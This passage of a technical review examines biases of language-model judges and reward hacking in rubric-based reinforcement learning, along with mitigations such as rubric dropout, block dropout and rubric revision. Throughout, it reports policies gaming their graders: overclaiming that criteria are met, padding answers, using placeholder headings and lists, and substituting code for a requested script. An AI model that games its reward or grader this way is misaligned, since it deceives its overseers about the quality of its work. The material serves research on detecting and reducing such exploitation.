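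A judge that is undecided between 3 and 4, and picks whichever is listed first, always gives a 3 with the usual order, 1 to 5. The five rotations of that order put every score in every position once, but the judge still averages only 3.2 because 3 comes before 4 in four of them. Adding the reverse of each rotation brings the average over all ten orders to 3.5, midway between the two scores.

Balancing doesn't restore every score exactly. Suppose a judge would give an answer the score *s*, but in a fraction *q* of cases it ignores the answer and takes the first option. Over the ten orders, the first option averages 3, so the average score is

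(1 − q) × s + 3q

With *q* = 0.2, a 5 becomes 4.6 and a 1 becomes 1.4. The scores move towards the middle of the scale but keep their ranking. If *q* is the same for every answer, GRPO cancels this compression when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

Xu and colleagues tested six open-weight judges on two sets of chatbot answers (MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench), news summaries from SummEval, and stories from HANNA. An unbiased judge would choose each of the five places 20% of the time. The next table shows how often the judges chose the first and last places on the two datasets with human ratings. It also shows how much the correlation with those ratings changed when the researchers averaged the ten balanced orders instead of running the usual order ten times.

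| Judge | HANNA: first / last place | HANNA: change in correlation | SummEval: first / last place | SummEval: change in correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4% / 18.9% | +0.075 | 27.8% / 16.8% | +0.083 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.2% / 20.6% | +0.021 | 20.3% / 21.1% | +0.018 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% / 21.2% | −0.009 | 20.9% / 23.7% | +0.050 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4% / 24.3% | +0.076 | 18.4% / 22.9% | +0.011 |
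| Gemma-3-12B | 21.3% / 24.9% | −0.004 | 21.6% / 24.3% | +0.035 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.9% / 29.3% | +0.070 | 11.5% / 31.4% | +0.027 |

GPT-OSS-20B favoured the option listed first, Gemma-3-27B favoured the one listed last, and GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no bias. Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options made no difference. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

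The bias also exists with only two options, which matters for rubrics where the judge marks each criterion as met or not met. On a two-point scale, Gemma-3-27B's bias is equivalent to choosing the option in its preferred position about 59% of the time instead of 50%. For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five options.

### Why averaging over orders helped

Balanced orders beat the usual order in 8 of the 12 cases, and in the other 4 the difference was too small to tell which was better. Ten randomly chosen orders did about as well as the balanced ones, with correlations that differed by at most 0.015, so a developer doesn't need to balance the orders exactly.

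Xu and colleagues conclude that averaging over orders improves agreement with people only when the judge is strongly biased, but their results support this only loosely. Gemma-3-27B had the strongest bias in the table, on SummEval, and averaging improved its agreement by 0.027, not much more than the 0.018 gain for the nearly unbiased GPT-OSS-120B.

As with averaging over wordings, part of the gain probably comes from a finer scale. At temperature zero, a judge given the same prompt ten times returns nearly the same whole number each time, while scores from ten different orders can average to 3.4 or 3.7. In direct support of this, Qwen3.5-9B's correlation with the HANNA ratings rose from 0.22 to 0.31 when the researchers raised its temperature, although its position bias stayed the same.

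The distinction matters for training because a developer who draws one random order per prompt still gets a single whole number for each answer, so any benefit of a finer scale requires several calls to the judge. Averaging three orders gave 70% of the gain from averaging ten, and averaging five gave 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%.

When Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to the same prompt, switching from the usual order to the balanced average also changed the winner on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these changes may have happened only because averaging broke ties between whole-number scores. That would help explain why the winner still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts with GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position bias.

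An earlier study, *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), found that the order of the score descriptions had some effect on individual scores but changed the overall distribution of scores very little, except for the small judge Qwen3-8B. The score attached to the reference answer, which the judge reads for comparison, had a much larger effect.

### Several criteria in one prompt

Listing several criteria in one prompt reduces the number of judge calls. With ten criteria and a rollout group of 16, a single prompt for all the criteria takes 16 calls instead of 160. But the order of the criteria then affects the scores. Xu and colleagues rotated the six HANNA criteria and the four SummEval criteria through every position and found a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion.

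On a five-point scale, a typical criterion's average score was 0.2 to 0.5 points higher in its best position than in its worst, and the largest gap was 0.80 points. For example, Qwen3.5-9B scored stories' engagement 0.52 points higher than usual when that criterion came first and 0.25 points lower when it came fourth. Averaging over criterion orders clearly improved the correlation with human ratings in half of the 12 cases, by up to 0.09. Random orders again did about as well as balanced ones.

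When all answers are graded under the same random draw, a shift that is the same for every answer cancels out, but the effect of one criterion on another doesn't, because it varies with the answer. For example, a story that earns a high mark for its plot might then get a generous mark for its style. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) lists entanglement between criteria as a known bias of judges, and cites work in which larger reasoning models were more vulnerable to it.

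### Changing the numbers on the scale

A developer could also vary what the numbers mean. The simplest way is to reverse the scale, so that 1 means excellent and 5 means poor. Subtracting the score from 6 converts it back, so a judge that follows the descriptions should end up with the same result.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested seven judges on five benchmarks this way. They also ran the normal scale twice to measure each judge's agreement with itself, much as Bellibatlu and colleagues did for rewording. On SummEval, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when the scale stayed the same and 80.8% when it was reversed. Agreement fell from 90.1% to 65.2% for GPT-4o-mini and from 86.2% to 81.9% for GPT-5.4. Reversal lowered agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and by more than two percentage points in 30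 of them.

Averaging the two directions raised the correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, by at most 0.040. The baseline was a single call, so part of the gain may come from having a second score to average.

Randomizing the direction of the rating scale without averaging scores from both directions could do more harm than good in training. If the judge mistakenly applies the usual scale when it is reversed, it gives an excellent answer a 5, which the conversion turns into a 1. The same error turns the worst answer's 1 into a 5 and leaves a middling answer's 3 unchanged.

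Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, varied the scale in three other ways. Five models rated the political leaning of news sentences, the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments on 16 different scales. To compare them, the researchers converted every score *r* on a scale from *a* to *b* to a common range from 0 to 1:

z = (r − a) / (b − a)

They then compared scales that differed in only one respect. The last column below shows how many texts moved between the bottom, middle and top thirds of the range.

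| What changed | Average shift (0-to-1 range) | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals or whole numbers | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points (3, 5, 11 or 21) | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Centred on zero or without negative numbers | 0.085 | 20.3% |

A detailed rubric made almost no difference to these shifts, but they varied widely by task. Between 29% and 40% of the toxicity ratings changed category, compared with 8% to 10% of the sentiment ratings.

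Rounding explains some of the shift in scores. If scores were spread evenly, rounding them to three values would shift them by 0.125 on average, close to the 0.146 that Jo and colleagues measured between the decimal and whole-number versions of the 3-point scale. On a 21-point scale, rounding would account for about 0.013 of the measured 0.078. The rest includes sampling noise, because the researchers didn't subtract the variation between repeated scores from the same model.

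### Mixing scales in a rollout group

Suppose one answer in a group gets 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 and another gets 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. With raw scores as rewards, the second answer gets the higher reward. When both scores are converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the first answer has 0.75 and the second 0.5. A developer who mixes scales within a group therefore has to convert the scores before computing advantages.

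If all answers in a group are graded on the same scale, GRPO already converts the scores, just as it cancels differences in harshness and spread between wordings. A developer who leaves out the division by the standard deviation still has to convert them, because a 0–20 scale would otherwise produce updates five times as large as a 1–5 scale. Reversed scales always have to be flipped, or training would reinforce the worst answers.

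The formula assumes that the judge uses both scales the same way, but the toxicity ratings show that this assumption can fail. On scales centred on zero, the models seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic", although the prompt gave that meaning to the lowest number. When decimals were allowed, the models placed 47% to 52% of the comments in the top third of these scales, compared with 12% to 22% on scales without negative numbers.

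A harmless answer might get a toxicity score of 0 on a scale from −5 to 5, which converts to 0.5, while a mildly toxic answer might get 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, which converts to 0.2. A policy trained to avoid toxicity would then be penalized more for the harmless answer. This error can cancel if both answers are scored on the same scale, because every score is compressed into the upper half of the range in the same way.

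Conversion can't recover differences that a coarse scale has rounded away. Four answers worth 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 would get 11, 12, 13 and 14 on a scale from 0 to 20, if the judge can make such fine distinctions. On a 3-point scale, all four would get the middle score and the policy would learn nothing from them. Conversion also can't help when the judge ranks the answers differently on different scales.

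### Locking the rubric

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RULERS*, keep the rubric fixed instead of randomizing it. Before any grading, a language model turns the rubric into a fixed checklist, which the judge then applies to every answer. The judge marks each item 0, 1 or 2 and has to support its marks with exact quotations. A program checks that the quotations occur in the text and caps the score if too few do. Finally, a statistical model fitted to human-graded examples maps the results onto the human scale.

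The researchers tested RULERS and four other methods with the original rubric, a reversed version and a paraphrased one. According to the main text, the reversed version changes the order of the criteria, but the example in the appendix reverses the order of the score descriptions. They plot the results without giving exact numbers. RULERS stayed fairly stable across the three versions, while methods that rely directly on the rubric's text tended to shift more. The methods differed less on WebNLG, where the rubric is short and simple.

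The table shows agreement with human graders, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, with the original rubric and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The first three methods used the same kind of recalibration, with 200 human-graded examples.

| Method | School essays (ASAP 2.0) | Summaries (SummHF) | Learners' essays (DREsS) | Descriptions of data (WebNLG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.541 | 0.366 | 0.345 | 0.561 |
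| CheckEval, another checklist method | 0.546 | 0.389 | 0.328 | 0.582 |
| RULERS | 0.708 | 0.398 | 0.529 | 0.614 |
| RULERS without the locked rubric | 0.677 | 0.341 | 0.506 | 0.548 |

RULERS has a large lead on the two sets of essays, but it keeps most of that lead without locking the rubric. Locking raised kappa by 0.02 to 0.07 on all four datasets, and none of these differences is clearly larger than the margin of error. The results are therefore better evidence for the method as a whole than for keeping the rubric fixed.

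A locked checklist also gives the policy a fixed target. Hong and colleagues warn that a standardized grader may be easier to game once people learn its scoring patterns, and a policy in training has thousands of steps to learn them. The recalibration wouldn't prevent this, because its last step stretches or compresses the scale without changing the ranking. An answer that ranks above the others because of an exploit would stay there. The calibration also uses answers written before training, so it may fit the policy's later answers poorly.

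The quotation check could be more useful, because it makes it harder for the judge to credit something the answer never mentions. But a policy could still add an easily quoted sentence that claims to meet the criterion.

### What to vary during training

Shuffling the score options or the criteria takes no extra judge calls if the developer uses a shared draw. Neither does randomizing the number of points on the scale, although coarse scales produce more ties. A developer can also use these methods with a locked checklist by keeping its wording fixed and shuffling the items.

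None of these experiments trained a policy, so we can only infer how much one could gain from a fixed order. As with the order of competing answers, a policy could benefit only if some kinds of answer trigger the bias more than others.

Training might reward vague answers if the rating options always appear in the same order. When an answer is hard to grade, a judge might default to the option in a particular position. If that position is last and the last option is always 5, a vague answer gets the top score. With random orders, the default score averages 3, which still raises a poor answer's score but no longer raises a good one's.

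The order of the criteria looks easier to exploit. If a high mark on the first criterion raises later marks, a policy could focus mostly on whichever criterion the judge grades first. With a random order, the policy would have to do well on all the criteria to get the same benefit.

A fixed scale might encourage a policy to do just enough to reach the next whole number, and changing the number of points on the scale would move those thresholds. The case for reversing the numbers is weakest, because it risks severe grading errors and there is no obvious exploit it would prevent.

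## Leaving out random rubric criteria during training

To find out what a policy learns from a varied grader, researchers have to train policies with and without the variation. *Rubric Dropout* (Minglai Yang and colleagues, August 2026) compares training on the full rubric with training that leaves a random part of every rubric out of the reward at each step. This changes which criteria count, but the judge still reads the same instruction and the same rubric at every step, so the results are only indirect evidence about rewording or reordering a judge's prompt.

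### From marks to reward

For each answer, the judge marks every criterion in a single call. A program then picks the criteria to leave out. It makes the same selection for all 16 answers in the rollout group and always keeps at least three criteria. If *m* is 1 for a criterion that counts at this step and 0 for one that doesn't, the reward is

r = (m₁w₁c₁ + m₂w₂c₂ + … + mₖwₖcₖ) / (m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + … + mₖwₖ)

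The medical rubrics have about 30 criteria on average. At a dropout rate of 50%, about 15 criteria, chosen at random each time a prompt comes up, determine the reward. The researchers use all the criteria when they evaluate the policy. Dropout needs no extra judge calls because the judge marks the full rubric anyway.

Yang and colleagues were mainly worried about criteria that recur across prompts, such as a demand for a well-organized answer. A policy can meet that demand everywhere by opening with a bulleted list, whatever the content. With dropout, the list earns a reward only about half the time. The same is true of every genuine way of meeting a criterion, so it was far from obvious that dropout would favour substance over tricks.

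### Fewer overclaims late in training

The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained them separately on medical and science questions from RubricHub, a large collection of prompts with machine-written rubrics. GPT-4o mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, was the reference judge. Every 20 training steps, both judges graded the policy's answers to 1,000 hard medical questions from HealthBench and 368 research questions from ResearchQA. None of these questions were in the training set, and their rubrics share no criteria with the training rubrics.

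Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy showed clear signs of reward hacking. On the medical questions, the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On the science questions, the reference score peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600.

The next table gives averages over steps 400 to 600, after hacking had set in. All values are percentages.

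| Policy | Reference score: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Overclaim: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 40.4 | 38.9 | 37.2 |
| Medical, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 41.2 |
| Medical, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 57.6 | 53.2 | 55.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 37.3 | 29.8 | 29.5 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 46.7 | 40.3 | 43.4 |
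| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 48.3 | 45.4 | 44.1 |

At 8 billion parameters, dropping about half the criteria raised the reference score by 2.0 points on the medical questions and 7.0 on the science questions. Overclaims fell in all 12 dropout runs. The better dropout rate varied with model size and subject.

The training judge, GPT-4o mini, scored the policies trained with dropout about as highly as the others. At step 600, it accepted 89.5% of the science criteria for the 8-billion-parameter policy trained on full rubrics and 88.3% for the one trained with 50% dropout. The reference judge accepted 46.0% and 53.4%, respectively, so the policy trained with dropout actually met more of the criteria.

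Most of the improvement came from criteria that require content. On the science questions, the share of comparison criteria that the reference judge accepted rose from 41.9% to 55.9%. On the medical questions, the share rose from 31.3% to 44.0% for awareness of the patient's context but hardly changed for communication (35.4% to 35.9%).

Late in training, the policy without dropout wrote answers that were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of its science answers hit the length limit. A length penalty might therefore have prevented some of the same decline.

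Yang and colleagues also tried other dropout rates with the 8-billion-parameter medical policy. Compared with no dropout, the late reference score changed by +0.6 points at a rate of 20%, +1.0 at 30%, +0.4 at 40%, +2.0 at 50% and −0.5 at 60%. They suggest that the score fell at 60% because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good. The overclaim at 60% was still lower than without dropout (37.8% against 40.4%), so a policy can overclaim less without giving better answers.

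### Slowing the decline or stopping before it

Dropout barely changed how good the policy was at its best. Here are the reference scores of the 8-billion-parameter policies at their best checkpoint and late in training:

| Training | Medical: best | Medical: steps 400–600 | Science: best | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 50% dropout | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

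A developer who trained on full rubrics and stopped at the best checkpoint would have a better policy than one who used dropout and kept training. The difference would be about 10 points on the science questions. Even with dropout, the science policy lost 16.4 points between its peak and step 600. If the developer stops at the best checkpoint with or without dropout, dropout adds only 0.3 points on the medical questions and 2.3 on the science questions.

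Stopping early requires detecting the peak, and the training judge's score can't be used for this because it keeps rising. Grading with the reference judge is more expensive, but perhaps less so than its price suggests. On the science data, the training judge grades roughly 20,000 answers in 20 steps. Having the reference judge grade 368 answers over the same period would add about a third to the cost, if the prompts are of similar length.

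*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a warning sign computed from the probabilities that the policy itself assigns to text, so it needs no second judge. This sign showed when a policy trained with a weak judge had stopped improving.

If dropout only slowed learning, the policy would go through the same decline later. Yang and colleagues tested this by extending the 8-billion-parameter runs with and without 50% dropout to two passes through the training data. The policy trained with dropout kept its lead. They also compared checkpoints at which the two policies had the same overclaim, because a policy that was only learning more slowly would have the same reference score at the same overclaim. After the first pass, the dropout policy had a higher reference score at every matched point on the medical questions, by 0.2 to 2.5 points, and led by an average of 1.6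 points on the science questions. These results support a real reduction in exploitation, although they come from only one pair of runs per subject.

It is less clear that the benefit comes from redrawing the criteria. The first 600 steps cover the training data about 1.3 times, so until roughly step 460 the policy sees each prompt only once, with one random selection of its criteria. Removing a fixed random half of each rubric before training would have had the same effect until then. The reference scores began to separate after their peaks near steps 200 to 240, so part of the benefit probably appeared before any prompt was repeated. That part might come from the shorter rubrics, or from recurring criteria that count on some prompts and not on others. A run with a fixed random half of each rubric would show whether redrawing adds anything, but Yang and colleagues don't report one.

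### Repeated runs and a second team

Almost every result in *Rubric Dropout* comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, which the researchers trained twice with 50% dropout. Its late reference score was 26.2% in the earlier run and 23.1% in the later one, compared with 23.2% in the only run without dropout. Dropout therefore gained 3.0 points in the earlier run, which the main results use, and almost nothing in the later one.

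Two runs of the same method thus differed by 3.1 points, more than the 2.0-point gain on the medical questions at 8 billion parameters. The 7.0-point gain on the science questions is more than twice the difference between the runs, so it is less likely to be due to chance, but a single repeat is not enough to estimate reliably how much runs vary.

The evidence that dropout reduces overclaim is stronger than the evidence for how much it does so. The main results include three runs (no dropout, 30% and 50%) for each of the six combinations of subject and model size, and the run without dropout had the highest overclaim in all six. If dropout made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 729.

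Another team, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), replicated the dropout test in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, where they compared dropout with their own method. They trained Qwen3-4B on chat, science and medical prompts from RubricHub, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Each policy went through its training prompts three times, so the random selection of criteria for each prompt did change between passes. The table shows scores without dropout first, then with 50% dropout.

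| Benchmark | Best checkpoint | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2.0 (chat) | 70.8 → 72.7 | 67.4 → 69.5 |
| ResearchQA | 80.0 → 81.8 | 79.6 → 81.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 43.9 → 47.5 | 40.7 → 45.0 |
| HealthBench | 55.2 → 57.4 | 53.8 → 55.3 |

Dropout helped on all four benchmarks, including at a rate of 30%. The GPQA result is especially useful because its questions are multiple-choice with known answers, so the policy can't raise its score by pleasing a judge. But the set has only 198 questions, and Xia and colleagues give no margins of error.

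Yang and colleagues found that policies reached similar peaks with and without dropout, but declined more slowly with it. In the replication, however, dropout raised the peak by about as much as the late average, and scores fell about as much from peak to late average with dropout as without it. On ResearchQA, the policy trained on full rubrics lost only 0.4 points after its peak, so preventing a late collapse can't explain a gain of nearly 2 points. Dropout might have discouraged exploits from early on, or it might have helped the policy learn, for example by keeping its answers more varied. Xia and colleagues don't report overclaims for these runs, which could help distinguish these two explanations.

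### Criteria that repeat each other

Dropping a criterion has little effect if another criterion in the rubric rewards the same thing. Suppose *r* criteria state one requirement in different words, and each drops out independently with probability *f*. The requirement disappears from the reward only if all of them drop out:

probability with independent dropout = fʳ

Yang and colleagues therefore also tested Block Dropout, which groups similar criteria and keeps or drops each group (a block) as a whole. The requirement shared by a group's criteria then disappears with probability *f*. With three similar criteria and a dropout rate of 50%, it disappears in one training step in two instead of one in eight.

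One of the medical prompts asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Its rubric has 16 criteria, and three of them form a block about the upper age limit:

- The answer notes that the condition is much less common after age 5 and very rare after age 7.
- It explains the sharp decline after about age 5 by the development of ligaments and bones.
- It has a section titled "Upper Age Limit" that gives both ages.

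If a program randomly drops exactly 8 of the 16 criteria, it removes all three that reward the section on age limits one time in ten. The rest of the time, a policy that includes the section still gets some credit for it.

Before training, the researchers grouped the criteria into blocks using a model that measures how similar two sentences are in meaning. The grouping isn't perfect. Two criteria in this rubric require the peak age of 2 to 3 years, but they are in different blocks, so one can still count when the other is left out.

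This redundancy weakens ordinary dropout considerably. Yang and colleagues estimate that dropping half of the criteria independently removed only about 20% of the variance in rewards within a group, because the remaining criteria carried much of the same information. They calculate that dropping criteria in blocks would raise this to about 30%. Both figures are rough because they come from answers to only eight science prompts.

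The table shows how Block Dropout compared with independent dropout at the same rate of 50%, in percentage points over steps 400 to 600.

| Model size | Medical: reference score | Medical: overclaim | Science: reference score | Science: overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | +0.8 | −2.7 | +1.5 | −1.7 |
| 4B (later runs for medical) | +2.8 | −1.3 | +1.8 | −2.4 |
| 1.7B | +1.9 | −3.4 | +2.2 | −2.7 |

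Block Dropout scored higher than independent dropout in every comparison except the earlier of two pairs of runs with the 4-billion-parameter medical policy. In that pair, Block Dropout scored 25.1% and independent dropout 26.2%. In the later pair, Block Dropout scored 25.9% and independent dropout 23.1%. Averaged over both pairs, Block Dropout's advantage is about 0.9 points. The reasoning behind blocks is sound, but gains of one or two points from single runs are too small to establish how much blocks help.

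Neither kind of dropout protects much against an exploit that works on most criteria at once. *OPD Before RL* (2026), which also trained policies on RubricHub, found that one policy increasingly claimed to have satisfied the rubric even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. The judge sometimes gave these answers high scores. If such a claim makes the judge more lenient on every criterion, it raises the score whichever half of the rubric is used. The researchers measured the effect by regrading the suspicious answers after instructing the judge not to reward such claims alone, a prompt change that targets one known exploit.

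### Giving more weight to informative criteria

A criterion that every answer in a group meets tells GRPO nothing about which answer is better. Instead of dropping criteria at random, a developer could give more weight to those that distinguish between answers. *RuACT* (2026) uses a simple version of this as a baseline. If a share *p* of the answers in the group meets a criterion, its weight is multiplied by

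1 + 2p(1 − p)

A criterion gets 1.5 times its normal weight if half the answers meet it, and its normal weight if all or none do.

Yang and colleagues tested a related method, POW3R, on the 8-billion-parameter medical policy. Its late reference score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training, and its overclaim, at 42.2%, was the highest of all the medical runs at that size. Its best checkpoint scored 31.0%, about the same as the best checkpoints of the other runs, so the lower late score again reflects a decline after the peak.

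One possible reason is that reweighting adds the most weight to a criterion just as the policy is learning to exploit it. The extra weight is greatest when half the answers use a trick, which happens as the trick spreads from a few answers to nearly all of them. A real skill also passes through this stage as the policy learns it.

This is weak evidence against reweighting in general. It comes from one run, and the 1.2-point deficit is much smaller than the difference between the two repeated runs. The researchers also used a simplified version of POW3R that doesn't smooth the weights over time or balance them within categories of criteria, as the original does.

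### Revising the rubric when an exploit appears

Randomly dropping criteria doesn't fix any of the flaws in a rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes this point about *Rubric Dropout* and repairs rubrics before training starts. Other researchers revise the grading during training, when they can see which exploits the policy has found.

In *CARE*, Li and colleagues first have GPT-4.1 write a trusted answer to each prompt. At every step, the judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with the trusted one and looks for criteria that the policy satisfied by a trick. For example, one user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric only required a script, so the policy wrote a computer program. The judge then added a criterion requiring a broadcast script. An answer that violates a criterion added this way gets a reward of zero, however well it meets the others. If the judge finds no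 exploit, it uses the comparison to make the rubric more demanding.

Li and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter policy's answers with GPT-4.1's. With a fixed rubric, the policy's win rate peaked around step 100, then declined. Adding two general criteria against exploitation delayed the decline until about step 220. With *CARE*, the win rate kept rising for all 300 steps and reached 47%, and three repeat runs each ended at 45%. The method made each training step take 41% longer.

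Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, apply a similar idea when the main reward comes from a reward model instead of a rubric. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's answers and lists habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then deducts 0.5 from the reward for each listed habit found in an answer. Without penalties, about 60% of replies in a counselling task began with "Okay" by the end of training, and almost every story in a creative writing task contained the word "galactic".

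The penalties raised the policy's late score on a counselling benchmark from 3.39 to 3.84 and its best score from 3.69 to 3.92. The model that graded this benchmark had also written the penalties, but a different grader found a similar lead. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on about 15,000 new pairs of answers that illustrated the known exploits. A policy trained against the new reward model still learned to exploit it, mostly in different ways, so a one-time repair evidently isn't enough when the policy can keep searching for new flaws.

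Xia and colleagues change how the criteria are combined but keep their wording. They sorted the criteria for chat prompts into five groups, such as factual reliability and communication style, and found that the total score could rise while parts of it fell. The policy gained more reward from listing extra material than it lost on the few criteria for concise answers. Randomly leaving out criteria doesn't correct this imbalance, because a group with many heavily weighted criteria still dominates the reward on average.

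Their solution is to compute a separate advantage for each group of criteria and average them with equal weight. On Arena-Hard, this raised the late score by 5.1 points over ordinary training, compared with 2.1 points for 50% dropout. On HealthBench, where the training rubrics were more balanced, the two methods performed about equally well. Neither method can reward a quality that the rubric omits.

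Targeted revision has larger reported gains than dropout, but only Xia and colleagues compared their method with dropout directly. *CARE* and the evolving penalties also use information from other strong language models, so part of their benefit may come from better guidance about what a good answer contains. *RARE* (2026) isolates the effect of a revision more carefully by continuing training from one checkpoint twice, with the same data in the same order, once with the old rubric and once with the revised one. The revised rubric led to better video scripts in all three comparisons.

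Revising the rubric also depends on recognising the exploit. When Li and colleagues had two other models check the exploits that *CARE* reported, both agreed with 95% of the reports. Without the trusted answers for comparison, they agreed with only 65%. A false alarm can do serious harm when violating the new criterion reduces the reward to zero. Dropout can act on exploits that nobody has noticed, but it affects sound criteria just as much.

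A developer could combine rubric repair with random dropout, although dropout could undo part of a repair. If a new criterion forbids an exploit but is left out of half the training steps, training rewards the exploit again in those steps. Yang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, giving each criterion its own dropout rate and setting it to zero for those that must always count.

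## Length preference and other errors that rewording leaves in place

Varying the judge's prompt can reduce an error only if some versions of the prompt don't produce it. A preference for long answers could easily appear under all of them, because rewording the instruction, reordering the criteria or renumbering the scale doesn't change an answer's length.

### Padding and useful detail

A longer answer often deserves its higher score. An explanation of yellow leaves that covers both pigments is longer and better than one that covers only chlorophyll. Verbosity bias is the part of a judge's preference for length that the content doesn't justify. To measure it, researchers need pairs of answers that differ in length but say the same thing.

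Zheng and colleagues tested judges for length preference in their 2023 work on MT-Bench. They took answers that contained a list, added a reworded copy of the list, and checked whether judges preferred the padded version. GPT-4 made this mistake much less often than the other two judges.

*Judging the Judges*, by Sadman Kabir Soumik, runs a similar test on newer judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts, so a good judge should declare a tie or prefer the original. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was the longer one cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer answer was better. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, but three of them also preferred the padded answers.

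The table gives the share of the 50 pairs in which each judge preferred the padded answer, minus the share in which it preferred the original. The last column comes from *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which reports the correlation between the judge's verdict and the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers.

| Judge | Preference for padded answers (−1 to 1) | Correlation between length and verdict |
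|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

Claude Sonnet 4's score amounts to a difference of six pairs, too few to show a bias against length. The two Gemini judges may also have favoured the padding because a Gemini model wrote it.

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found no correlation above 0.011. They conclude that verbosity bias is now small. But Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had correlations close to zero, clearly preferred padded answers in the other test. The two MT-Bench answers usually come from different models and differ in much more than length, so a length preference that decides between nearly identical answers may rarely affect the verdict. Fuller answers are also often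 better, so even an unbiased judge would probably favour them slightly. A correlation of almost exactly zero is therefore hard to interpret.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a measure that allows for justified preferences:

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter

A judge has a length bias of 20 percentage points if it is right 90% of the time when the better answer is longer but only 70% of the time when the better answer is shorter. Preferring longer answers only when they are better does not count as bias. This measure can mislead if one group of pairs is harder to judge than the other.

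Length seems to matter most when the answers are about equally good. In *AudioJudge* (2025), all the tested models preferred the longer of two spoken answers that people had rated as equal. This preference hardly affected the ranking of the systems that produced the answers, because only about 20% of the pairs were ties. But answers in a rollout group are often close in quality, so even a mild preference for length could often decide which ones training reinforces.

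### Why answers grow during training

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, medical answers became 4.1 times as long and science answers 2.4 times as long. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, they became 2.8 and 1.6 times as long.

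The rubrics could explain this growth even if the judge had no verbosity bias. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular style. Less than 9% was on criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content. An answer that mentions more things therefore satisfies more of the rubric, even if the judge marks every criterion correctly. When the researchers compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, longer answers satisfied the presence criteria more often (a correlation of 0.53). The other criteria showed no such relationship.

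Answer length grew more under the weaker judge, perhaps because that judge had a stronger verbosity bias or because extra text gave it more chances to award credit by mistake. Each combination of judge and subject had only one training run, so even this difference in growth is uncertain.

*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) also found that answers lengthened rapidly without a length penalty, while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), removing the length penalty made answers grow without limit. Under ordinary GRPO, however, answers on the same task shrank to almost nothing, because the policy could earn the reward without writing out its reasoning.

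### Swapping the answers or changing the prompt

Judging a pair in both orders can't remove verbosity bias, because the same answer is longer in either order. In *Judging the Judges*, swapping the answers changed the strength of the preference for padded answers by at most 0.16 in either direction.

Swapping the answer order can also make verdicts less accurate when the worse answer is superficially appealing. Soumik tested the five judges on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has attractive distractions. Treating verdicts that changed with the order as ties lowered every judge's accuracy, by 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, because it discarded correct verdicts.

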